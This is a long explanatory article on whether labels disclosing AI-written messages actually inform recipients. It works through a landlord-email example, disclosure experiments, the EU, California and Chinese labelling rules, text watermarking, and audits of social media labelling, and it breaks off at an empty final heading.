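# Do labels on AI-written messages reach and inform the people who receive them?

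## What an AI label is and what must happen for it to inform a reader

An AI label is a visible notice that artificial intelligence wrote or helped write a piece of content. It can be a line at the foot of an email, a tag above a social media post or a credit under a news headline. Readers have few other ways to tell, because AI text passes easily for human writing and detection software is unreliable. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues note both problems in *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of how newsrooms might disclose their use of AI.

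Much of the public argument about labels concerns faked pictures and videos, but ordinary messages between people raise a different problem, because the reader knows the named sender and takes the words as that person's own. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy named the use of AI in such messages and defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. This definition covers both a corrected spelling and a letter composed entirely by software. Even before chatbots were in common use, they observed that senders commonly did not disclose the AI's part and that recipients presumably assumed the sender had written the message.

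### A landlord's email

In an invented but ordinary case, a tenant writes to her landlord about a leaking ceiling. An AI tool drafts a reply that apologises for the delay and promises a plumber on Thursday, and the landlord reads the draft and sends it. Futurism, summarising a New York Times story, reported that some property managers use AI chatbots to handle tenants' inquiries and complaints and to chase rent. It also reported that EliseAI, which supplies such chatbots, serves the owners of about 2.5 million US apartments.

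The landlord is the sender, the person or organisation in whose name the message goes out. The tenant is the recipient, who reads the message but did not choose or operate the AI and has no control over any label. The provider is the company that supplies the drafting tool, and the platform is the email service that carries and displays the message. The provider decides whether the tool adds a label. The landlord can keep, reword or delete that label, and the platform determines what appears on the tenant's screen.

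She could still guess, but the evidence suggests that she won't. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a marketing project, and ChatGPT had written every version. They told some participants that Alex had written the text alone, others that a chatbot had written all of it, and others that it could be either. The rest heard nothing about AI. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity and diligence.

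Zhu and Molnar randomly assigned what each participant was told. In large groups, random assignment spreads age, temperament and everything else about evenly, so a researcher can attribute a difference between groups to what people were told. They also preregistered the experiment by filing a dated record of their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data, so anyone can check whether they changed the plan after seeing the results.

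Studies in this field use many different rating scales. To compare them, researchers divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result is a standardised effect size, usually written d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The d was 1.69 between participants who believed Alex wrote the email and those who believed AI did. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rating in the "human" group was higher than about 95% of the ratings in the "AI" group. The d was 0.07 between participants told "human" and those told nothing, a statistically insignificant gap that chance could easily produce.

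The group who heard that it could be either makes it possible to put a number on suspicion. Zhu and Molnar treat a judgment under uncertainty as a weighted average of the two certain judgments:

rating when unsure = P(human) × rating if human + P(AI) × rating if AI

Solving for P(AI) gives 19.4%, so people who had just read a description of AI chatbots still behaved as if there were about an 81% chance that Alex wrote the email. The same calculation gives about zero for the people who heard nothing. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI within the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else. In an article in The Conversation about this experiment and a second one, which together had more than 1,300 participants, Molnar reported that even frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than people who never used it.

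People become warier when someone raises the question. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked readers of an unlabelled message about public policy who had written it. Of these readers, 39% thought a human had, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. But nothing in a landlord's email about a plumber raises the question, so a tenant who doesn't already suspect AI needs a label to find out. A real tenant who has had a dozen stilted replies from the same office may well be quicker to suspect it than a volunteer imagining a stranger, so the zero is probably too low for some recipients.

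### The forms a disclosure takes

The plainest disclosure is a sentence in the body of the email, such as "I used an AI tool to draft this reply". The landlord would have to write it, or keep it if the tool wrote it. A disclosure can also go in a signature line under the landlord's name, such as "Drafted with AI assistance". A tool can add this line to every message automatically, but it appears among the phone numbers and confidentiality notices that few people read.

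A platform tag appears outside the message, in the interface of the service that displays it. Kusters and colleagues list several in use on social media. Meta attaches "AI Info" labels that expand to show details, YouTube has "Altered or synthetic content", and TikTok distinguishes "AI-generated" from "creator labeled as AI-generated". A platform's tag may depend entirely on the sender's own disclosure, as TikTok's second wording suggests. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on European labelling rules, describes the usual mechanism, an upload toggle or disclosure field in which the person posting declares that AI made or altered the content.

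A machine-readable mark is a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a reader cannot see, so it is not itself an AI label. Metadata is information stored alongside the content. A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A mark can hold far more information than a label. The European code of practice discussed in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* encourages metadata that identifies the AI system, its provider and the time of generation. Mozilla's *In Transparency We Trust* distinguishes this indirect disclosure from direct disclosure to people, and concludes that none of the most common methods of either kind is adequate. The tenant learns nothing from a mark in the landlord's email until her email program reads it and displays a notice, which is the AI label.

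An AI label, whatever its form, describes how someone made the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media feeds, distinguishes these process-based labels from harm-based labels, which warn that content may mislead. "Drafted with AI" on a plumber's message doesn't warn the customer that the message may be wrong. It also doesn't show how much the AI did. A landlord who dictated every point and used AI only to tidy the grammar could use the same label as one who never opened the tenant's complaint. In a laboratory study of 32 people, Kusters and colleagues tested four ways of showing readers how a journalist and an AI had divided the work on an article, and the plain textual disclosure conveyed it worst.

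### The chain from sender to reader

Safety researchers have long held that a warning must get through a series of stages. In the communication-human information processing model, which Mayhorn and Wogalter summarise in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010), a warning goes from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must then switch attention to it, keep attention on it, understand and remember it, and fit it to existing beliefs before it can affect motivation and behaviour. A block at any stage prevents the later ones. The psychologist William McGuire had earlier split persuasion into twelve steps. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Information-Processing Paradigm*, each step depends on success at all the steps before it.

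In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) use the same structure to argue against disclosure laws. They reviewed evidence on loan terms, medical consent forms, contract small print and other disclosures, and concluded that success "requires an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. An AI label is much easier to understand than a mortgage document, so their pessimism about comprehension may not fully apply, but their point about the length of the series still does.

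For an AI label, four links are enough. Someone attaches the label to the message. The label arrives with the message and appears on the recipient's screen. The recipient notices it, and she understands what it means. The probability that a label informs the recipient of an AI-written message is then

P(informed) = P(attached) × P(delivered, given attached) × P(noticed, given delivered) × P(understood, given noticed)

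Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, calculated only over the messages that got through the previous link. A reader cannot notice a label that never arrived or understand one she never noticed, so the multiplication is exact even if the links are not independent.

Here is the formula at work, with invented numbers. Suppose that landlords send 1,000 AI-drafted emails and attach a label to 80% of them. Of those 800 labels, 90% arrive intact, which leaves 720. Tenants notice 70% of the labels that arrive, or 504, and understand 80% of the labels they notice:

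0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.403

About 403 tenants in 1,000 end up informed, although no single rate fell below 70%. The Communication Initiative compares a persuasion campaign to a chain, no stronger than its weakest link. Because the rates are multiplied, the result is lower than even the lowest rate whenever any other rate is below 100%. Improving a single step therefore has a limited effect. If every landlord in the example attached a label, the number of informed tenants would rise only to 504.

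Figures from separate studies can mislead when combined in the formula. A laboratory study that shows every participant a label measures noticing or understanding only among people who received it, so its result does not show how often labels inform people in general. The studies may also cover different groups. Landlords who label willingly may write clearer labels than those who are required to, in which case a rate measured for one group would be misleading for the other.

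Even when a label reaches readers, they may not understand or believe it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed each participant a work email or a social media post from a person identified as JT. They then told the participant that JT had written it alone, had used an AI tool to help refine it, or had left the writing entirely to the tool, and immediately asked who the author was. Of the participants told that AI was the sole author, 22.3% answered wrongly, as did 18.4% of those told that JT had AI assistance and 4.1% of those told that JT wrote alone. Some of them may have misread the statement and others may have disbelieved it, but the question cannot separate the two. A less noticeable label, such as a small grey line under a signature, is unlikely to inform readers better than these direct statements did.

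### Knowing, believing and trusting

If the label reaches the tenant and she understands it, three things might change: whether she knows that AI drafted the email, whether she believes that a plumber will come on Thursday, and what she thinks of the landlord, whose apology may now seem less sincere. Studies of labels often report one of these outcomes under a heading that suggests another, even though a change in one does not imply a change in the others.

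Gallegos and colleagues found that an AI label can inform readers about who wrote a message without detectably changing how much it persuades them. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-known policies, and randomly told them that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. In the group told about the AI, 94.6% accepted that it was the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed that rise by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 2. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either. In contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the reduction its title describes,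 but limited effects on anything else.

Learning that AI was used can also lower trust in the sender without lowering belief in the message. When Sahebi and colleagues told participants that JT had used AI to help with a social media post, trust in JT averaged 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.59 for a post that JT wrote alone. But across posts and emails together, participants were about as willing to rely on the information in AI-assisted text as in human text. In work emails, the closest match to the landlord's, AI assistance made no significant difference to trust (5.38 with assistance, 5.53 without), but trust fell to 4.11 when AI wrote the whole email. A disclosure penalty is a fall in the recipient's opinion of a sender or a text caused by learning that AI was used.

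The tenant may trust her landlord less because she has misunderstood the label, so such a penalty does not prove that the label worked. If she takes "AI-generated" to mean that nobody read her complaint, she is wrong, since the landlord read the draft and has booked the plumber. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people made this sort of mistake. They rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, even true ones by human writers, because they assumed that the AI had worked without human oversight.

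Labels can also make people wary of the wrong things. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI images reduced belief in the false claims that accompanied them. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims with human-made ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* suggests that this happens because people confuse the authenticity of a picture with the truth of the text beside it.

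Reading a label correctly does not always lower the recipient's opinion of the sender. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, found that an AI label made an apology seem less warm and a message of blame seem less cold. They attribute this to readers treating AI-assisted words as weaker evidence about the sender. By that logic, a label on the landlord's apology would slightly lower the tenant's opinion of him, and a label on a curt demand for rent would slightly raise it, even if she understood both equally well. To find out whether she understood, a researcher has to ask her what the label means and compare her answer with what the landlord did.

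These reactions also affect the first link of the chain, whether the sender attaches a label. A landlord who expects the tenant to think him lazy has a reason to delete it. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails". *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study of 727 people, found that writers, who control the label, consider disclosure less necessary than readers do. Where senders are free to choose, nobody can estimate P(attached), the first term in the formula, without knowing how recipients respond. The law can take that choice away from the landlord, but only for the messages it covers.

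## Which messages the law requires to be labelled

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets the rules on disclosing AI-written content. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks in the content their tools generate. Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, must label deepfakes and certain published text. For AI-written messages, the deployer is the sender. If a landlord runs his flats through a company, the company is the deployer, not its employees.

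Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a judgment could still change the boundaries the Commission sets.

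A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. Anyone with grounds to think that a provider or deployer has broken the rules can complain to the national authority, but a tenant who doesn't suspect that a message was written by AI has no reason to complain.

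### Dealing with an AI system directly

Only the provider must tell people that they are in direct contact with AI. This duty covers chatbots and voice assistants, and it can also cover email, because the Commission counts a single message and a single reply as an interaction. A traditional out-of-office reply is not covered because it doesn't involve AI.

The word "directly" excludes most office email from the rule. The Commission gives the example of customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate. The customer may read sentences that software wrote, but she is dealing with the employee, so nobody has to notify her that AI was used. But the Commission says the duty still applies when a human merely could step in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need a notice unless people have properly reviewed and sent them as the main parties to the conversation.

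The rule covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and the Commission lists managing correspondence among those tasks. An agent that writes to people must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Its provider often can't know in advance whether a message will go to a person or another machine, and must then design the agent to disclose itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

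The provider can choose the form of the notice, and one of the Commission's examples is an AI label at the top of an agent's email. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including complaint handling. The system must also disclose that it is an AI if someone asks.

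A provider can leave out the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt, and points out that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one. Zhu and Molnar's experiments support this caution, since even frequent users of AI did not suspect its use in an ordinary email.

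### Marks that only software can read

The marking duty covers far more messages, because it applies whatever the tool's user does with the text. The provider must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and supply a means of detecting the mark. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

A tool does not have to mark light edits, such as correcting the grammar of the landlord's email or translating it. It must mark the result if it summarises the tenant's complaint, or rewrites the landlord's reply so that the style, structure and meaning change. Whether an edit counts as polishing or rewriting depends on the case, and many email tools do both.

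*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can meet the duty. Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it. Signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the duty.

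The code generally requires pictures, video and formatted documents to carry both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code exempts very short text and requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). A landlord's message promising to send a plumber on Thursday could easily be shorter than that and carry no mark.

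Even if an email is marked as AI-written, the tenant may have no way to detect the mark. Providers must normally offer their detection tools to anyone who might see the content. But watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to restrict those detectors for now to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, which would probably exclude the tenant.

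Article 50 requires that people receive the relevant information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission takes first exposure to be the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the detection tool. The mark is therefore useful only to readers who can use the detector and are already suspicious enough to do so.

The code encourages providers whose tools can produce deepfakes or public-interest text to include an option that lets users add a visible label "at their own discretion". Neither the option nor its use is compulsory.

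### Text published for the public

Only one part of Article 50 requires the sender to label text. It applies when a deployer uses AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

Each part of that phrase narrows the duty to label. The Commission counts text as published when it is open to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. This excludes messages in small closed chat groups, notices on a company's internal network, and correspondence between individuals, even when it is professional. The text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that matters to society at large, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The Commission's examples include a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile and an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.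 A consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client is outside the rule.

Text that meets all these conditions still needs no label if a person has reviewed it, or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For the review to count, the Commission says someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check or cursory approval is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the exemption no longer applies. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out who that is and how to contact them.

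When a label is necessary, the code requires the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in a national language where the law demands it. The label goes where readers can recognise it without clicking, such as at the top of the text or beside the headline.

### Four versions of the landlord's email

If the landlord and tenant live in the EU, how he uses the AI and where the words appear determine what the law entitles her to know.

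| Version | Provider's duty | Landlord's duty | What the tenant must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the email; the landlord reviews and sends it | Mark the text, unless it is very short | None | Nothing |
| An AI agent writes and sends the email | Make the agent disclose that it is AI and acts for the landlord; mark the text, unless it is very short | None | That she is dealing with an AI acting for the landlord |
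| The landlord uses AI for a private message and sends it himself | Mark the text, unless it is very short | None | Nothing |
| The landlord posts AI-written text publicly | Mark the text, unless it is very short | Label it if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless the review exemption applies | That AI generated or manipulated the text, if the landlord's duty applies |

The first version, from the original example, is probably the most common way to use AI for email. It becomes harder to classify if the landlord approves twenty drafts in a minute without opening them, though the emails would look the same to the tenant. He still sends them, which suggests that she is not dealing with the AI directly. But he has not properly reviewed them, and the Commission warns against using the mere possibility of review to avoid disclosure. A court might decide that the tool's provider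 owed the tenant a notice.

In the second version, the agent must be designed to give the notice. If the landlord's company built the agent, or modified someone else's system and put it into service under its own name, it becomes a provider and takes on that duty. Otherwise the landlord can rely on the firm that supplied the agent to build in the notice.

In the third version, the tenant lives downstairs and the landlord invites her to a birthday party. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity from deployers' duties. This changes little, because he already had no duty to label correspondence. The exemption does not extend to providers, so an agent that sent the invitation would still have to identify itself. An email about rent or repairs isn't covered by the exemption, even if the landlord has only one flat to let, because the Commission treats any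 activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional.

Posting a notice about the plumber's visit on a public website would not require a label either, because one building's ceiling is not a matter of public debate. An AI-written article on the same website about bacteria in the city's water supply would need one, because it concerns public health. The landlord could avoid the label by having someone competent check the facts and by taking public responsibility for the article.

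### California's rule for patient messages

California requires senders to label the kind of message that Article 50 lets them leave unlabelled, but only in health care. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The communication must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. It must also tell the patient how to contact a human provider or employee, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' summary of the law (2026).

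The law requires clinics to place the disclaimer prominently at the beginning of an email and to keep it on display throughout an online chat, according to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024).

But the law doesn't require a disclaimer if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the communication before it goes out. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) calls this the most important limit. Suppose a patient asks about a blood test, and the clinic's software drafts an answer saying that one value is slightly high and she should repeat the test in two weeks. The answer must start with a disclaimer if the software sends it automatically, but not if her doctor reads the draft and sends it unchanged. The law also exempts messages about appointments and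 billing.

California's law has a similar result to the EU's. Under both, the patient learns about the AI when the software writes to her on its own, but not when a clinician properly reviews and sends its draft. California puts the duty on the clinic, while the EU puts it on the company that supplies the software. California's law also gives the patient a way to reach a human.

### Why reviewed text is exempt

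The main argument for the exemption is that human review reduces the danger. Bontcheva and colleagues link the risks of deception and manipulation to public-interest text that deployers publish "without human review and editorial control". Once a competent person has checked the facts and accepted legal responsibility, an error is less likely and the reader knows whom to hold to account. A summary on LexBlog describes California's law as balancing the aims of relieving health workers of administrative work, making the use of AI more transparent and limiting its harms. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a clinician read each message, because reviewed messages don't need the disclaimer.

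A label on reviewed text could also mislead people who take "AI-generated" to mean no human oversight, as readers did in Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment. And if nearly every message carried a label, people might stop looking at the labels. The Commission calls this risk "banner blindness" in its advice on notices from chatbots and agents.

The objection is that human review does not tell the recipient who wrote the words. The code strengthens this objection, because in it Bontcheva and colleagues explain that the label is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not to show whether its content is trustworthy. Human review makes a text more trustworthy but does not change its origin. If readers have a right to know the origin, a reviewed text needs the label as much as an unreviewed one.

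How much this matters depends on what the recipient wants from the message. The landlord's check is more useful to the tenant than a label would be when she needs the right date for the plumber's visit, but with the apology she may care more about whether the words are his own.

The recipient also has to take the review on trust. The code requires publishers to have a review policy and people to carry it out, but not to document the review of each text. California's phrase "read and reviewed" does not itself require a fact-check or any minimum effort. A doctor who approves forty drafts in a morning may have read each one carefully or barely looked at them, and patients cannot tell which. The exemption is easiest to defend when someone other than the sender can check that the review took place.

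### China's visible label and the request to remove it

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can perceive, from implicit labels in a file's metadata. Providers of services such as AI writing tools must either put an explicit label at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or display a prominent notice around it. The measures contain no exemption for text that a person has reviewed.

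A landlord in China who used such a tool would therefore start with a labelled draft. However, Article 9 of the measures allows him to ask for output without the explicit label. The provider may agree once the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how he uses it. The provider must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the unlabelled output. The authorities may be able to trace the text through that record, but the tenant has no access to it.

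The measures require the landlord himself to declare AI-generated content and use the service's labelling function when he posts it through an online service that distributes content. That wording fits a social media post much better than an email to one tenant, so he may be able to send her an unlabelled draft privately without anyone breaking a rule. The measures also forbid people to delete or hide labels maliciously, but it is unclear whether this covers a landlord who removes a label only because it looks untidy.

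China also requires services that distribute content to check files for implicit labels and add a visible notice when they find one, although platforms do not always do this. In the EU, a service that only transmits other people's content has no labelling duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission strongly encourages such services to preserve marks and labels, but the Act does not require the tenant's email provider to show them to her.

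## Whether the label survives delivery

When the landlord copies a draft from a chatbot's window into an email, he copies only the text of the draft. A notice elsewhere in the window, such as a reminder that AI can make mistakes, stays on his screen, where only he sees it, and he already knows he used AI. A drafting tool built into the email program has the same problem even though he doesn't have to copy anything, because a notice beside its "write" button isn't part of the message either.

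### From the tool to the inbox

Metadata can travel further, but only with a file. The main standard is Content Credentials, a signed record of which tool made or processed a file and when. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), develops it. According to an OpenAI help page, PDFs exported from its supported tools contain this record, so a formal letter sent to the tenant as a PDF could include a record of its origin. If the landlord pasted the same letter into the body of an email, the email would not include the record.

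*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes signed metadata as fully reliable in the sense that nobody can forge it. But it fits only richer file formats, is easy to remove, and is often lost by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can destroy the metadata, and that a screenshot doesn't include it.

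A statistical watermark survives pasting because it lies in the choice of words. Google added one to its Gemini app in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024), and OpenAI has described its own version, textGrain. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then using these probabilities to pick one at random. textGrain prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities, each favouring different tokens, and a secret key selects the set for each pick. The sets average out to the model's original probabilities, so the prose looks normal. A detector with the same key checks whether the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

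In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model is about to write that the plumber will "come" (60%) or "arrive" (40%). One set changes these odds to 80 and 20, the other changes them to 40 and 60, and the key selects each set half the time. The average is still 60 and 40, but the word that the selected set favours now appears 70% of the time, the average of 80 and 60. A writer without the key would use it only about 50% of the time. Over ten such choices, marked text would contain seven favoured words on average and unmarked text five, but unmarked text reaches seven by chance about one time in six. Over 200 choices, the averages would be 140 and 100, and unmarked text would almost never reach 140 by chance.

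A three-line email about a plumber gives a detector little text to analyze, even if the AI tool marked it. Heavy rewriting and translation weaken the mark. It is also weaker in text that leaves the model little choice of words, such as a date or an exact sum.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* reports a test of watermark detection with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, the detection rate was highest in Spanish, at 69.0%, and lowest in Romanian, at 42.2%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the languages that had scored below 60%, which raised their rates. It still calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. The test used the model's responses to prompts, not emails that people had edited and sent. If a landlord edited an AI-written email before sending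 it, the watermark would probably be harder to detect.

Some AI-written emails have no watermark. OpenAI adds one to ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and businesses that build on its models can choose whether to turn it on. Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Even developers can find it hard to learn whether a tool adds a watermark. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first said that text from Google's programming interface had no watermark, but after checking with the team said that it did.

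The tenant almost certainly can't check her email for a watermark, because the companies restrict access to their text detectors, as the EU code allows. OpenAI considers applications only from research, academic and similar institutions, while Anthropic also accepts them from law enforcement, civil society groups and some business customers. A later reply in the Google thread confirms that no public tool can verify text from Google's hosted models.

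All three companies let the public check files. OpenAI accepts images, audio and PDFs, and Google DeepMind offers everyone a detector for images, video and audio, according to *Google SynthID*. Anthropic's public checker looks for Content Credentials in files and does not check text, according to *Check if a file was made with Claude*. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that California's law on detection tools likewise covers images, video and audio but not text.

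A public text detector would not be enough, because each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark, as T J Thomson, a researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age. The tenant would have to know which tool her landlord used or try every detector. Puccetti proposes a single public verifier that would check a text's metadata and then send the text to each participating company's detector, but this requires the companies to cooperate.

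A positive watermark check, like a visible label, would not show how much the AI did. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy a human draft could end up with a marked document. People can also remove marks deliberately, and Puccetti concludes that no single technique produces marks that are both hard to remove and hard to forge.

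A signature line such as "Drafted with AI assistance" has none of these difficulties. It is ordinary text, so it arrives with the rest of the email and the tenant needs no software to read it. If the landlord deletes it before sending, the failure is in attachment, the first link in the chain, and not in delivery. The line can also be lost later, since a tenant who pastes the paragraph about the plumber into a message to her flatmate will probably leave the signature out. The flatmate will then read AI-written text with no label.

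### Audits of social media platforms

An automatic platform tag depends on more steps than a signature line does. The AI generator must mark the file, the mark must survive uploading, and the platform must read it and display a label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identified nine platforms that say they look for such marks, including Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, has twice tested whether AI-made posts receive labels. Both audits covered images and video, not text. The auditors made the content with AI themselves, so they knew that every post should have received a label. A researcher who counts labels in an ordinary feed has to guess which posts are AI-made.

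In the first audit, published in October 2025, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta made 516 posts over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

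Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content he posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label also depended on how he had made the content and which device he uploaded it from.

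### Where the labels were lost

Some of the failures began with the tool that made the content. In March, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it sits on the steering committee of the group that develops them. It used an older kind of photo metadata instead. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reported that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

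In other cases the file had a valid mark that the platform did not read. IPTC's analysis of the March results suggests that Instagram checked the older metadata but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could read only the simpler version of Content Credentials that OpenAI used, not Google's. A properly marked Google image would therefore get a label on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would fix many of these mismatches without any change by the platforms.

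Even when a platform reads a mark, it may not show users a label. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Other labels appear only after a click. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to several platforms, only YouTube gave any sign that it wasn't real, according to the AI Incident Database. Viewers had to open the video's description to see the label, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* had said that most labels would appear in the expanded description, with a more prominent one on videos about sensitive topics such as health or elections.

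### What the platforms replied and changed

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about the October audit. They did not dispute its findings, and they described AI labelling as unfinished work that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

Several of them have since made changes. By March, Google was adding Content Credentials more consistently. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images, so that a signal might remain when metadata is lost. YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content to directly below the player, or onto the picture for short videos. It also began labeling videos automatically when its systems detect significant realistic AI use that the creator hasn't declared. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says creators can correct a mistaken label, unless the content was made with YouTube's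 AI tools or has metadata showing that AI generated all of it.

A newer test suggests progress. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On 21 September 2026 they uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from new, empty accounts and looked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

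| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the second test used more AI tools and far fewer files. The small sample can't explain a rise as large as Instagram's, but the choice of tools could explain part of it. Progress was also uneven, since YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September.

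They then downloaded posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect. Anyone who saves such a picture and posts it elsewhere may therefore pass on a file that the next platform cannot recognise as AI-generated.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and recorded where the labels appeared. Every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest appeared only in the post's description. They also examined a sample of 500 posts by hand and identified 43 deepfakes among those found through searches on subjects such as war and floods. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label, about half the rate in the upload test, in which most files still had their marks when they reached the platform.

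### No comparable figures for email

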